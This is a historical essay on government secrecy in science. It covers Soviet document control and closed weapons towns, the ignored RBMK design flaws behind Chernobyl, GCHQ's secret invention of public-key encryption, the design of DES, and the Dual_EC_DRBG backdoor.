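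Harrison describes how Soviet officials tracked a secret document from its typing to its burning. The typist noted on the back how many copies existed and where each one went. The sender and the recipient each entered the document in a ledger. Important offices counted their secret papers on the first of each month, and at least two officials signed the count. When nobody needed the document any longer, officials burned it and signed a statement saying so. The ledgers and inventories were secret too, so officials had to track them as well. When one KGB office in Lithuania changed hands in 1965, it had 2,600 pages of correspondence ledgers and only 1,400 pages of documents in files.

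Requiring two signatures gave colleagues a reason to watch each other, because both would suffer if the count was wrong. Losing a document could cause trouble for years. In 1944 Stalin's war cabinet sent a secret telegram to a factory manager who was away, and a local party secretary took charge of it. Five years later someone asked where the telegram was. The investigation took two years and ended in a report to Stalin's chief of staff, but nobody could establish who was to blame.

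Even in a police state, the habit of secrecy needed constant enforcement. Harrison thinks most officials complied because they worried about their careers. But when one person took a shortcut, others copied it, and carelessness could spread through an office until an inspector arrived. In 1944 the head of the labour camps complained that some camps left top-secret papers where prisoners could get at them.

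The KGB also decided what level of secret information, if any, each government employee could see. Someone without a clearance had little chance of promotion, even in a job that had nothing to do with weapons. Harrison and Zaksauskienė suggest in *Counter-Intelligence in a Command Economy* that KGB control over employment may have selected against talent. It is hard to measure how much this harmed Soviet research.

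### Prison laboratories and a closed city

The secret police also ran prison design bureaus, known as *sharashki*, where arrested scientists and engineers worked mainly on military projects. In 1941 the department in charge of them took a secret name, the 4th Special Department. A November 1949 order extended the system to civilian research. The department closed in 1953, after Stalin's death. The prisoners included the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and Leon Theremin, who invented an electronic musical instrument and a listening device.

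Guards in a sharashka could control whom a prisoner met and what he sent out, so secrecy there did not depend on a norm. The main purpose of a sharashka was to get work out of people the state did not trust. According to Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki*, a popular account, the Bolsheviks distrusted specialists trained before the revolution but still needed their experience, so they accused these specialists of sabotage and made them work as prisoners. Many of the arrests were less carefully planned than this suggests. For example, the police arrested Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who later wrote a novel about a sharashka, for criticising Stalin in letters, and only afterwards made use of his training in mathematics.

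The nuclear weapons programme treated its leading scientists much better, although they had little choice about joining. Andrei Sakharov, who later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, had twice turned down offers to leave his work in theoretical physics. In June 1948 the authorities put him in a secret group working on a hydrogen bomb, and this time, he wrote in his memoirs, "nobody bothered to ask my consent" (quoted in sakharov.space, *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*). That autumn he refused to join the Communist Party and told a KGB general that he condemned the mass arrests of innocent people, but he went unpunished because the project needed him.

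In March 1950 Sakharov moved to Sarov, a closed town about 500 kilometres from Moscow, surrounded by barbed wire. The physicists called it "the Installation". Official documents used cover names, including Arzamas-75 and Arzamas-16, although the real town of Arzamas was 80 kilometres away. An outsider would not have learned from these names where the laboratory was or what it did. Prisoners had built the town's plants, roads and housing. Until 1953 Sakharov saw columns of them pass his window every morning with guards and dogs.

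Sakharov and his family had half of a comfortable cottage and a very large salary, while people in the surrounding villages lived in extreme poverty. In 1953 he received a doctorate for his secret work without defending a dissertation, and that October, at 32, he became the youngest full member of the Academy of Sciences. The government also gave him a Stalin Prize, a large sum of money, a car and a country house. His Academy title partly solved the problem that American weapons designers had with their public résumés, because other scientists could recognise the title even if they could not read the work that had earned it.

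These privileges did not make up for the isolation. In 1969 Sakharov gave away his savings of 139,000 roubles, which sakharov.space puts at more than 100 years of ordinary earnings. He said he had saved so much partly because he had hardly ever left the Installation. He had also rarely spoken to anyone, even his relatives.

By then he had lost his post. In July 1968 a Dutch newspaper published an essay in which he criticised Soviet policy. According to the extract from his memoirs in Time's *Sakharov*, he told Yulii Khariton, the Installation's scientific director, the morning after he learned of its publication. He flew to Moscow that day and never returned to his office. The minister, Efim Slavsky, reminded him that he had enjoyed the same privileges he now criticised the country's leaders for having. Scientists who owed their houses, salaries and reputations to secret work had much to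 lose by speaking openly, and most of Sakharov's colleagues stayed.

### Secrecy in open science

Before publishing unclassified research, a Soviet scientist needed a commission at his institute to certify that the paper disclosed nothing secret. The state censorship agency, Glavlit, also controlled what went into print, using lists of banned information that it usually reissued each year. Siddiqi reports that the list grew from a few pages in the early 1930s to 183 pages in 1987.

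The lists were themselves secret, so people who could not consult them often assumed that more was forbidden than actually was. Members of an institute's commission also had reason to be cautious, because they could get into serious trouble for approving a paper that contained a secret but risked much less by delaying a harmless one. Under the Soviet system there was no general assumption, as there had been on Breit's committee in 1940, that secrets would eventually be made public.

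Secrecy delayed the publication of some Soviet research on nuclear fusion as a source of energy by years. In 1950 Sakharov proposed using a magnetic field to keep hot gas away from the walls of a reactor, and he worked out the theory with his former supervisor, Igor Tamm. A paper by Sakharov on their 1951 work was published in 1958. The research was meant for power stations, but it had grown out of the hydrogen bomb project and used some of the same physics.

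Secrecy also restricted what scientists could read and whom they could meet. Libraries kept censored books in special storage units. Because Sakharov had worked on weapons, the authorities barred him from the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from many countries discussed nuclear disarmament. He first attended one in 1988, the year before he died.

The bomb also gave physicists some protection that other scientists lacked. In June 1952 a navy newspaper attacked Einstein's theory of relativity as reactionary. Similar campaigns had already done great damage to Soviet genetics. That December, eleven physicists, including Sakharov and Tamm, wrote privately to Lavrenty Beria, the security chief who ran the atomic project. They told him that relativity and quantum theory were the basis of nuclear technology, an argument geneticists could not make for their own field. The threatened purge did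 not happen, though the letter can't be given all the credit, because Stalin died three months later.

### How much the secrets cost

Harrison tried to measure how much effort went into managing secret papers. He used the archive of the Lithuanian KGB, which the Hoover Institution in California holds on microfilm. The archive's electronic catalogue describes each file separately, so he could sort the files by keywords. He left out case files on individuals and counted only files about running the organisation.

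| Period | Management files | Share that dealt with tracking secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1953 | 1,992 | 8% |
| 1954–1982 | 1,003 | 34% |
| 1983–1991 | 438 | 71% |

Harrison treats the middle period, 1954 to 1982, as the normal one. Before 1954 the KGB and its predecessors were mostly fighting armed resistance to Soviet rule, work that accounts for three quarters of the files. The figure for the last years is misleading because 249 ledgers happen to survive from 1984 and 1985. Officials probably burned most ledgers from other years, so the true share for the middle period may have been higher than 34 per cent.

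For comparison, Harrison estimates that the American government's spending on protecting classified information in 2010 equalled about 3 per cent of its spending on staff and related costs in defence, foreign affairs and justice. London's police spent about 5 per cent of their budget on routine paperwork in a recent year. He concludes that the Soviet burden was about ten times as heavy as either.

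This comparison is shaky because the American and British figures measure money, while the Lithuanian figure measures surviving files. A third of the files need not have taken a third of the staff's time. In 1973 about 1.3 million secret items went in or out of the Lithuanian KGB's offices, or roughly 1,000 per employee and four per employee each working day. That was a real burden, but it would still have left time for other work.

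Harrison is also cautious about applying the figure to other organisations. Every Soviet agency had a first department and followed much the same rules, but the KGB probably handled a larger share of secrets than most, and he did not study a research laboratory. The safest conclusion is that Soviet secrecy created a large amount of paperwork about other documents, and that laboratories had to do some of it.

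### The reactor warnings

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry away heat. The fullest account of the design's faults is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the nuclear safety group that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It includes a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg.

A reactor runs at steady power when *k*, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, is exactly 1. A small fraction of the neutrons, β, come out seconds after the fission, and this delay makes the reactor controllable. If *k* exceeds 1 by more than about β, the other neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, and power can multiply within a fraction of a second.

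The RBMK had two features that could raise *k* dangerously. The first was its cooling water. Water absorbs some neutrons, and steam absorbs far fewer, so *k* could rise when the water boiled. The extra power then produced more steam, which raised the power again. The designers had calculated that a complete loss of water would eventually shut the reactor down. But calculations from 1980 onwards showed that losing all the water would raise *k* by about 5β once the fuel had been in use for some time.

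The other was the control rods, which operators lowered into the reactor to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. Most rods had a length of graphite beneath the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water below it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. Full insertion took 18 seconds, so if most of the rods were up, an emergency shutdown could begin by increasing the power.

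The first serious warning came on 30 November 1975, when an accident at the Leningrad plant destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. Yet in May 1976 a commission at the ministry responsible for the design called for more work on the effects of steam, and the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. Nobody carried out these recommendations before Chernobyl. Shteynberg's commission found the official explanation unconvincing and reported that the people in charge of RBMK plants never learned the real causes.

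The operators did receive a new rule, which required them to shut the reactor down if the absorbing power of the rods still in the core fell below that of 15 standard rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that he and staff at other plants thought the rule was meant to help them keep power even across the core. Dyatlov had an interest in defending the staff, but the IAEA advisers agree that the operators did not understand the rule's importance for safety. Feynman had refused to leave the Oak Ridge staff similarly uninformed. The Chernobyl control room also had no convenient display of the rods' absorbing power, which a computer about 50 metres from the control console took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate.

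Engineers discovered the problem with the rods in late 1983, while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. They also found it at Chernobyl's fourth unit, which later exploded. The Kurchatov Institute warned that an emergency shutdown might speed up the reaction and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief design organisation told the other plants about the effect and said it would limit how many rods operators could withdraw, but it never imposed the limit or changed the rods. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The planned limit was also too weak. Shteynberg's commission calculated that it would have allowed the margin to fall to between three and five rods.

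On the night of 25–26 April 1986, the staff at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps running as it slowed down after a power cut. Reactor power fell much too low, and they could raise it only to 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700. To keep the reactor going they withdrew almost all the rods, and the margin fell below 15. They probably did not know its value. When the test began, the pumps slowed, more of the water turned to steam, and *k* rose. The staff then triggered an emergency shutdown, which sent the rods in from the top. The IAEA advisers think the insertion of the rods was probably decisive in destroying the reactor, although nobody knows for certain what started the power surge. The advisers also criticise the staff for changing the test while it was under way.

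Soviet officials kept the problem with the rods out of the account they gave foreign experts in Vienna that August, though insiders had known about it for years. They blamed the operators for most of the accident, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, they admitted that the effect of steam had contributed. By early June the government's investigators had reports describing several of the design faults. Foreign analysts used the partial data from Vienna to model the accident, and some could not reproduce the surge in power from steam alone. They looked for another cause and proposed the effect of the rods, which Soviet experts confirmed in 1987.

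Secrecy's role in causing the accident is less clear. The IAEA advisers blame poor communication, unclear responsibilities and a weak regulator, and do not name secrecy as a separate cause. The designers knew about the rods and could have changed them, so a lack of information does not explain why they failed to act. Dyatlov argued in Nuclear Engineering International that it would have been better to make the reactor meet its design standards than to explain its dangers to the staff.

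Still, secrecy made inaction easier. Censors restricted news of accidents, and RBMK operators elsewhere did not learn why the Leningrad reactor had failed. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building was responsible for the reactor's design and also ran the nuclear weapons programme. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety was part of the same ministry. Engineers inside the system had found the flaw, but no independent body both knew about it and could insist on a repair.

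### Building weapons quickly

The weapons programme is the best evidence that strict secrecy can coexist with successful research. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. On 12 August 1953 it tested a hydrogen bomb with a yield of 400,000 tons of TNT, nearly thirty times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had exploded a much more powerful device nine months earlier, but it was far too large to use as a weapon, so sakharov.space calls the Soviet device the first hydrogen bomb suitable for combat.

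Fuchs, Hall and other spies deserve much of the credit for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but less for the hydrogen bomb of 1953. The Soviet physicists knew from intelligence that Americans were working on one, but Sakharov proposed the basic design himself in 1948, and his colleague Vitaly Ginzburg soon improved it. Secrecy kept their group apart from other physicists, but its members could still build on each other's ideas, as the scientists at Los Alamos had.

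Money and coercion probably contributed more than secrecy to the success of the Soviet bomb programme. The state gathered some of its best physicists in one place, paid them extremely well and used prisoners to build what they needed. Sakharov could not refuse when Beria personally proposed that he move from his Moscow institute to the bomb laboratory. Secrecy does not explain why the bombs worked, though it may have helped by hiding the programme's progress from the United States.

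Weapons designers also got clearer feedback than reactor designers. If a bomb failed its test, the designers and the officials who had ordered it knew within seconds. The flaw in the RBMK's control rods was dangerous only under unusual conditions, so a reactor could produce electricity for years without anyone at the plant noticing the flaw. When engineers did find it, the ministry had little reason to interrupt production for a fault that had not yet caused an accident, and no outsider could force it to.

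## Cryptography at GCHQ, IBM and the NSA

In the 1970s, cryptographers working in secret made two discoveries that open researchers later made independently. The first was public-key encryption, which was discovered by mathematicians at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The second was differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers. Designers at IBM knew of it but kept it secret after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. Both discoveries eventually became public, so it is possible to estimate how many years of advantage the secrecy gave.

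### A cipher with no shared secret

A cipher uses a key, which is a string of digits, to scramble a message. Until the 1970s the sender and the recipient both needed the same secret key, and somebody had to get it to them safely. A network of 1,000 stations needs 499,500 keys if every pair has its own. Cocks (2008), in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, recalls that demand for secure communications grew rapidly in the 1960s and that managing the keys took a lot of labour.

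James Ellis worked on this problem at CESG, the part of GCHQ that protected British communications. Like everyone else, he assumed that two people could not communicate securely without first sharing a secret. Then he came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories, whose author proposed that the person receiving a telephone call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the recipient could subtract it because he knew what he had added. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis writes that he wondered in bed one night whether an ordinary cipher could work this way, and proved in a few minutes that one could.

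Ellis gave his proof in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* in January 1970. It uses three enormous look-up tables, which the enemy may also have. The recipient picks a random number *k*, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, *x*. The sender uses *x* and the second table to encrypt the message, and the recipient uses *k* and the third table to decrypt it. The entries are in random order, so an eavesdropper has to search them one at a time. For a message of 100 bits (ones and zeros), there would be 2¹⁰⁰ entries to search, or about 10³⁰. A table that large would be impossible to build as well as to search, so Ellis had shown only that "non-secret encryption" was possible in principle.

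Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, within six weeks of joining GCHQ. He had just given up a doctorate in number theory at Oxford. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says that his mentor, Nick Patterson, described the problem to him one afternoon and that he laid the groundwork for a solution at home that night. He thinks it helped that he did not know how many people had already tried, some of whom had decided that Ellis's idea was crazy.

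The method depends on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) gives the whole scheme in about a page, and small numbers are enough to follow it. The recipient picks the primes 5 and 7 and announces their product, *n* = 35. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the power *n*, divides the result by *n* and sends the remainder. Here 2³⁵ is 34,359,738,368, so the remainder is 18.

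To recover the message, the recipient needs two more numbers, which he can work out because he knows the primes:

- He looks for a number that, multiplied by 5, leaves 1 when divided by 6 (that is, 7 − 1). This is 5, because 25 = 4 × 6 + 1. He then calculates 18⁵, which leaves 2 when divided by 7.
- He looks for a number that, multiplied by 7, leaves 1 when divided by 4 (that is, 5 − 1). This is 3, because 21 = 5 × 4 + 1. He then calculates 18³, which leaves 2 when divided by 5.

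The only number from 0 to 34 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both divisions is 2, so that was the message. The scheme works because of a theorem of Fermat's. If *q* is prime, raising a number to a power that is one more than a multiple of *q* − 1 does not change its remainder on division by *q*. In the first calculation, the sender and recipient together raised 2 to the power 35 × 5 = 175, which is one more than a multiple of 6.

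The number 35 is easy to factor into 5 and 7, so a real key needs much larger primes. Cocks estimated that the two correspondents' work would grow roughly as the square or cube of log *n*, and that the eavesdropper's would grow at least as fast as the fourth root of *n*. For a 100-digit product, that is about 12 million steps at most for the correspondents and at least 10²⁵ for the eavesdropper. Mathematicians have since found much faster ways to factor numbers, so modern keys are longer, but the eavesdropper's work is still far greater than the correspondents'.

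Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend of Cocks, described a different method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). It works like putting two padlocks on a box. The sender locks the box and posts it to the recipient, who adds a second lock and posts it back. The sender then removes her own lock and posts the box again, and the recipient removes the remaining lock.

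He later found a simpler method. Both parties know a base and a modulus, say 3 and 17. One secretly picks the power 3 and sends the remainder when 3³ is divided by 17, which is 10. The other secretly picks the power 5 and sends the remainder for 3⁵, which is 5. Each raises the number he receives to his own secret power and takes the remainder again, and both get 6. An eavesdropper who has seen only the 10 and the 5 must work out one of the secret powers to get the same result, and this is very hard if the numbers are large. The two can then use the result as the key to an ordinary cipher.

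### Why GCHQ left it on the shelf

GCHQ told its allies about Cocks's method but did not use it. Cocks told Chalkdust that the agency considered using it very seriously and decided, correctly in his view, that it would cost too much. Computers were so slow that the method needed special hardware, and even then it would have been slow. Ellis had been trying to save money on distributing keys, so an expensive replacement made little sense.

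Williamson (1976) was more hopeful about the machinery but less sure of the mathematics. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, written in August 1976, he estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key, and that special hardware could be much faster. He thought current technology was good enough. But he had delayed writing the note partly because he had "come to doubt the whole theory", since he had no proof that his method was secure. He also regretted lacking the background to understand a relevant paper in the open literature.

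The journalist Duncan Campbell puts much of the blame on secrecy. In *Going to War over Prime Numbers* (1999), he points out that an academic with Williamson's doubts could have consulted the best mathematicians in the world. The complaint is fair, but they could not have given Williamson the proof he wanted, because nobody has yet proved that either his method or Cocks's is secure. Users trust the methods because many able people have attacked them in public for decades and failed, and a small closed group can't gain that kind of confidence on its own.

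### The public discovery

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed public-key encryption at a conference in June 1976. That November they published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which contained the same key exchange as Williamson's. In April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a practical cipher in a memorandum, then published it in a journal in February 1978. The cipher is called RSA, after their initials. Ellis regarded Cocks's scheme as a special case of RSA, because an RSA user can choose the power to which the sender raises the message, while Cocks always used *n*.

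The open researchers also saw uses that do not appear in Cocks's or Williamson's notes. Diffie and Hellman introduced the digital signature, in which a person marks a document with a private key and anyone can check the mark with the matching public key. Signatures are most valuable between strangers, such as a shop and its customer. GCHQ served soldiers and diplomats who already had a chain of command, which may be why nobody there pursued the idea. Cocks says he did not foresee where the technology would go.

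Campbell reports that American designers of systems for verifying arms control treaties adopted digital signatures as soon as they heard of them. One leading designer learned of the idea from *Scientific American*, and by 1986 RSA was running in sealed boxes around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Campbell argues that the world was less secure while the mathematics stayed secret. He probably overstates this, since the open discovery followed within a few years and computers were slow in the meantime. But his example shows that classification kept the idea from people in a friendly government who could have used it.

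### Credit, twenty years late

Cocks found out that others had reinvented his method when he read about it in *Scientific American* over lunch. He could not tell anyone outside GCHQ about his own work. He found it awkward when academics who had heard rumours sometimes asked him about it.

Ellis wrote his history in 1987, and GCHQ kept it secret for another ten years. He explained that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only when keeping it clearly brings no further benefit. By that test GCHQ could have released the history at once, because it described only techniques that were already public. Officials may have worried that it would show how far ahead the agency had been and invite guesses about its current abilities, but it is hard to see what the extra decade of secrecy protected.

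The release came in December 1997, partly because Cocks was due to give a public talk on a new idea about public-key cryptography and expected questions about his earlier work. Ellis had died shortly before. In 2010 the IEEE, an international body of electrical engineers, honoured the three men for the invention.

Secrecy also made the claim difficult to check. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, told Campbell that the papers on the agency's website were incomplete and did not say where they had first appeared. CESG would not supply copies of the originals, so a sceptic could suspect that someone had improved the online versions. Diffie accepted that the claim was probably right in substance. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports that GCHQ's director released two of Ellis's 1970 papers to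 accompany a speech in 2016, but the agency had already put the text of at least one of them online by 1999.

The evidence is weakest for Williamson's key exchange. Ellis says Williamson wrote it up long after he thought of it, but the first dated account is the note of August 1976, only three months before Diffie and Hellman's paper. Bobby Inman, a director of the NSA, claimed that his agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. Campbell found no evidence for this and suspects that Inman had heard about the British work. A scientist working in the open would have had a dated receipt from a journal, like the one Szilard kept for his reactor paper in 1940.

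### Closed communities

Ellis thought cryptographers needed "closed communities" to keep up the quality of their work without revealing it to outsiders. Campbell reports that both GCHQ and the NSA circulated highly classified technical journals so their staff could share ideas. The GCHQ papers read much like ordinary research. They cite one another, thank colleagues for suggestions and invite corrections, and Ellis says he "published" his theorem when he means he issued a secret report.

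Cocks believes that people at GCHQ shared unfinished work more readily than people at a university. In his view, an academic would not present an idea in a seminar if he could not make it work, whereas people at GCHQ wanted the solution and did not much mind whose it was. He says academics who join the agency need training in this. The practice is close to Merton's common ownership of findings, but limited to the agency, and it may work better there because nobody is racing to publish.

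But credit could still go to the wrong person. Ellis described the key exchange inside the agency so often that colleagues credited him with it, and he used his history to insist that it was Williamson's. A closed institution can also reward people with rank, and Cocks became GCHQ's chief mathematician. The NSA has a Cryptologic Hall of Honor, though one of its members, Diffie, made his name by publishing. His nomination, quoted in the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, credits him with creating "an entire new field of scientific inquiry".

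GCHQ's staff could read open journals despite the secrecy, but Cocks found he had no time to keep up with the theory. Although the agency had plenty of secrets by then, it still needed people in touch with current research, so as chief mathematician he pushed for closer links with universities. He sponsored research posts and later set up the Heilbronn Institute in Bristol, where academics spend half their time on problems from GCHQ.

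### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages between cash machines and its central computer. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), an American government agency, asked in 1973 and 1974 for proposals for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. With advice from the NSA, it chose IBM's design, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The NSA gave Walter Tuchman, who led the IBM team, a clearance and worked with him on the cipher.

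DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks, using a 56-bit key and sixteen rounds of the same scrambling operation. Each round passes bits through eight tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The cipher's strength depends on the S-boxes, because the rest of it is so regular that an attacker could undo it with simple algebra. NBS published every table, but nobody explained how IBM had chosen the entries.

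The reason was differential cryptanalysis. Before each S-box, the cipher mixes in the key by flipping every message bit that lines up with a 1 in the key. If an attacker has the machine encrypt two messages that differ in known places, the same flips apply to both, so they still differ in the same places. The attacker can therefore follow the difference between the messages without knowing the key, until it reaches an S-box.

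An ideal S-box would spread the output differences evenly. For any given difference between inputs, there are 32 pairs of inputs and 16 possible output differences, so each output difference comes from two pairs on average. But in the first S-box of DES, one input difference produces the same output difference in eight of the 32 pairs. An attacker can use such likely outcomes to predict how a difference will change over successive rounds. If the final difference matches the prediction, he learns something about the key.

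Coppersmith (1994) revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM's designers, including himself, knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". They designed each S-box so that at most eight of the 32 input pairs with a given difference produce the same output difference, and they arranged the cipher so that a difference would soon spread to several S-boxes. The most likely remaining pattern of differences survives two rounds about once in 234 attempts. An attacker can skip some rounds at the beginning and end but still has to get through twelve, so he succeeds about once in 234⁶, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴, attempts. The key's owner would have to encrypt that many messages of the attacker's choosing, which is hopeless in practice.

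Coppersmith explains that after discussions with the NSA, the team decided not to publish its reasons. Publishing the design rules would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers and reduced the United States' advantage over other countries.

### Strengthening or sabotage

Outsiders quickly noticed that the S-boxes were not random. In 1976 a Stanford group that included Hellman and Diffie worked out several of the design rules by studying the tables, but they could not tell what the rules were for. A designer has to choose the entries carefully, and so leaves a pattern, whether he wants to block a secret attack or to build in a hidden weakness, or "trapdoor", for his own use.

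NBS held a workshop on the cipher that September. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records an IBM designer saying that the team had found its design rules independently, but that some coincided with classified ones, so the team had agreed to keep them to itself. One participant had found no weakness in the structure of the S-boxes, but said it might resemble one that could hide a trapdoor. The designer replied that IBM had not built one in and had found none in 17 man-years of analysis. Most of those present believed him, though they agreed that outsiders could check the cipher more easily if they knew the rules.

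The staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in the *Unclassified Summary* (1978) that the NSA had not tampered with the design of DES. The full study was classified, so people who distrusted secret assurances about DES also had to take this conclusion on trust. The NSA was trying to restrain academic cryptographers at the time, which probably added to the distrust.

The suspicion about the S-boxes was almost certainly wrong. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered differential cryptanalysis in the late 1980s. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, they broke an eight-round version of DES in minutes on a personal computer, but the full cipher resisted their attack. Their result is much better evidence than IBM's word, because they were trying to break the cipher and had no obligation to the NSA.

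The Senate committee found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a reduced key was sufficient. With a 56-bit key, an attacker who tries every key faces 2⁵⁶ of them, about 7 × 10¹⁶, and each extra bit would have doubled the work. At the workshop, estimates for a machine that could search all the keys ran from $20 million to $200 million. Participants judged 56 bits adequate for business at the time, but the critics correctly expected electronics to get cheaper. Schneier notes in *The Legacy of DES* that in 1998 a machine costing $220,000 could find a key in a few days.

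The NSA had to protect American communications and read foreign ones, and the two decisions together would have suited both jobs. Strong S-boxes kept anyone from breaking the cipher with a shortcut, while the short key meant that an organisation with a very large budget might break it by trying every key. This motive is inferred, and the agency has given a more innocent account. According to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), an NSA official named George said the agency had wanted to make only necessary changes and to be sure that no attack was better than trying every key. It did not submit its own cipher because it expected little trust. George had trouble reconstructing even this much because, he told GCN (2011), many people had been on teams he had not known about, which amazed him, and the teams' notes did not always agree.

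### Dual_EC_DRBG

Thirty years later, a similar suspicion turned out to be justified. Ciphers need random numbers for their keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST, the successor to NBS, approved a random number generator from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG. It relied on two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical curve, and the standard did not show that they had been chosen at random.

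In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever chose the points *P* and *Q* could predict the generator's output if they knew a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. At each step the generator takes an internal number *s*, outputs most of the digits of *sQ*, and uses *sP* to make its next internal number. Someone who knew *d* could reconstruct *sQ* from the output, multiply it by *d* to get *sP*, and then compute every number the generator would produce from then on.

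Shumow and Ferguson could prove that a trapdoor was possible but not that anyone held the key. In 2013, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, newspapers reported that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards and identified this generator as one of them. NIST told users to stop using it and withdrew it the following year.

The NSA's conduct over the S-boxes did not protect users here. Users cannot tell whether an agency that asks for trust without giving reasons is helping them, and a user who had learned from DES to ignore suspicions of the NSA would have been worse off. The better lesson from DES is that designers should explain their choices. By 1997 NIST was already doing this for the successor to DES, which it chose through an open competition. Susan Landau, an engineer at Sun Microsystems, credits DES with helping to create the community of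 public cryptographers who could take part, because it gave them a serious cipher to study.

### How many years secrecy bought

| Discovery | First record in secret | Open publication | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years |
| Cipher based on two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 to February 1978 | 3 to 4 years |
| Key exchange | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months, perhaps more |
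| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |

GCHQ gained very little from its lead in public-key encryption because it did not use the method. Secrecy may have kept the method from the Soviet Union for a few years, but Soviet engineers would have faced the same slow computers. By keeping it secret, Britain gave up the credit, any patents and the chance that an outsider would find a better use for the idea.

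During the sixteen years that differential cryptanalysis stayed secret, the NSA could have used it to read foreign messages in ciphers whose designers had never heard of it, though no public record shows whether it did. The secrecy also harmed civilian designers. In the 1980s the Japanese telephone company NTT produced a cipher called FEAL. Bert den Boer broke a four-round version in 1988 by comparing the encryptions of related messages, and in 1990 Sean Murphy showed that 20 chosen messages were enough to break that version. IBM's designers could have warned NTT about this kind of attack before NTT began work on FEAL.

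The secret knowledge also had limits. Around 1993 Mitsuru Matsui, a Japanese cryptographer, developed linear cryptanalysis, another attack on DES that needs less text than the differential method. Coppersmith wrote that one stronger rule for the S-boxes would have made DES more resistant to this attack, but as far as he could remember, IBM had not used that rule. Either the NSA did not know of the attack in 1974 or it did not pass on the defence. Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since differential cryptanalysis, but according to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Coppersmith chose not to answer.

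## American universities and government secrecy, 1940–1985

The academics who rediscovered public-key encryption expected to publish their work, as most university researchers did by the 1970s. But during the Second World War and for two decades afterwards, several leading American universities ran large secret laboratories for the armed forces. Protests against the Vietnam War pushed some of these laboratories off campus. The government then tried to control sensitive unclassified research through patent secrecy orders, export law and voluntary review. In 1985 President Reagan adopted a simpler rule, which required officials to classify federally funded fundamental research if they wanted to keep it secret.

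### Classified laboratories and theses

Before 1940 the United States placed almost no restrictions on the exchange of scientific information. According to *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, this changed during the war, partly because the government put secret projects such as radar into university laboratories. The projects' success brought far more military funding for research after 1945, and much of the new work was classified. By then many scientists were used to secrecy and accepted it even for some basic research.

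Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *How the Cold War shaped science* describes how classified research at universities grew rapidly in the early 1950s. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened Lincoln Laboratory in 1951 to work on air defence, and its Instrumentation Laboratory, under the engineer Charles Stark Draper, designed guidance systems for missiles. Stanford engineers studied how to jam enemy radar. The University of California managed both Los Alamos and Livermore.

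Some universities also accepted classified theses, including some by military officers who came to MIT to study with Draper. A doctoral thesis normally goes into a library, where any scholar can check what it adds to the field. Only people with a clearance can read a classified thesis, so the university has to find cleared examiners, and the graduate cannot show the work to most employers. In return, students got to use equipment and work on problems that they would not have found in an open laboratory.

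In a 1954 talk, Lloyd Berkner gave examples of the problems secrecy caused researchers. He was president of Associated Universities, the non-profit organisation that ran Brookhaven National Laboratory, and he did not object to classification as such. In one, a scientist listens to a colleague present a paper and realises that a classified project has already done the work or disproved the argument, but he can't say so, and his colleague goes on wasting time and money. In another, a scientist knows from classified research that a government policy is wrong. He criticises it in public without being able to give his evidence, so people condemn him and ignore the criticism.

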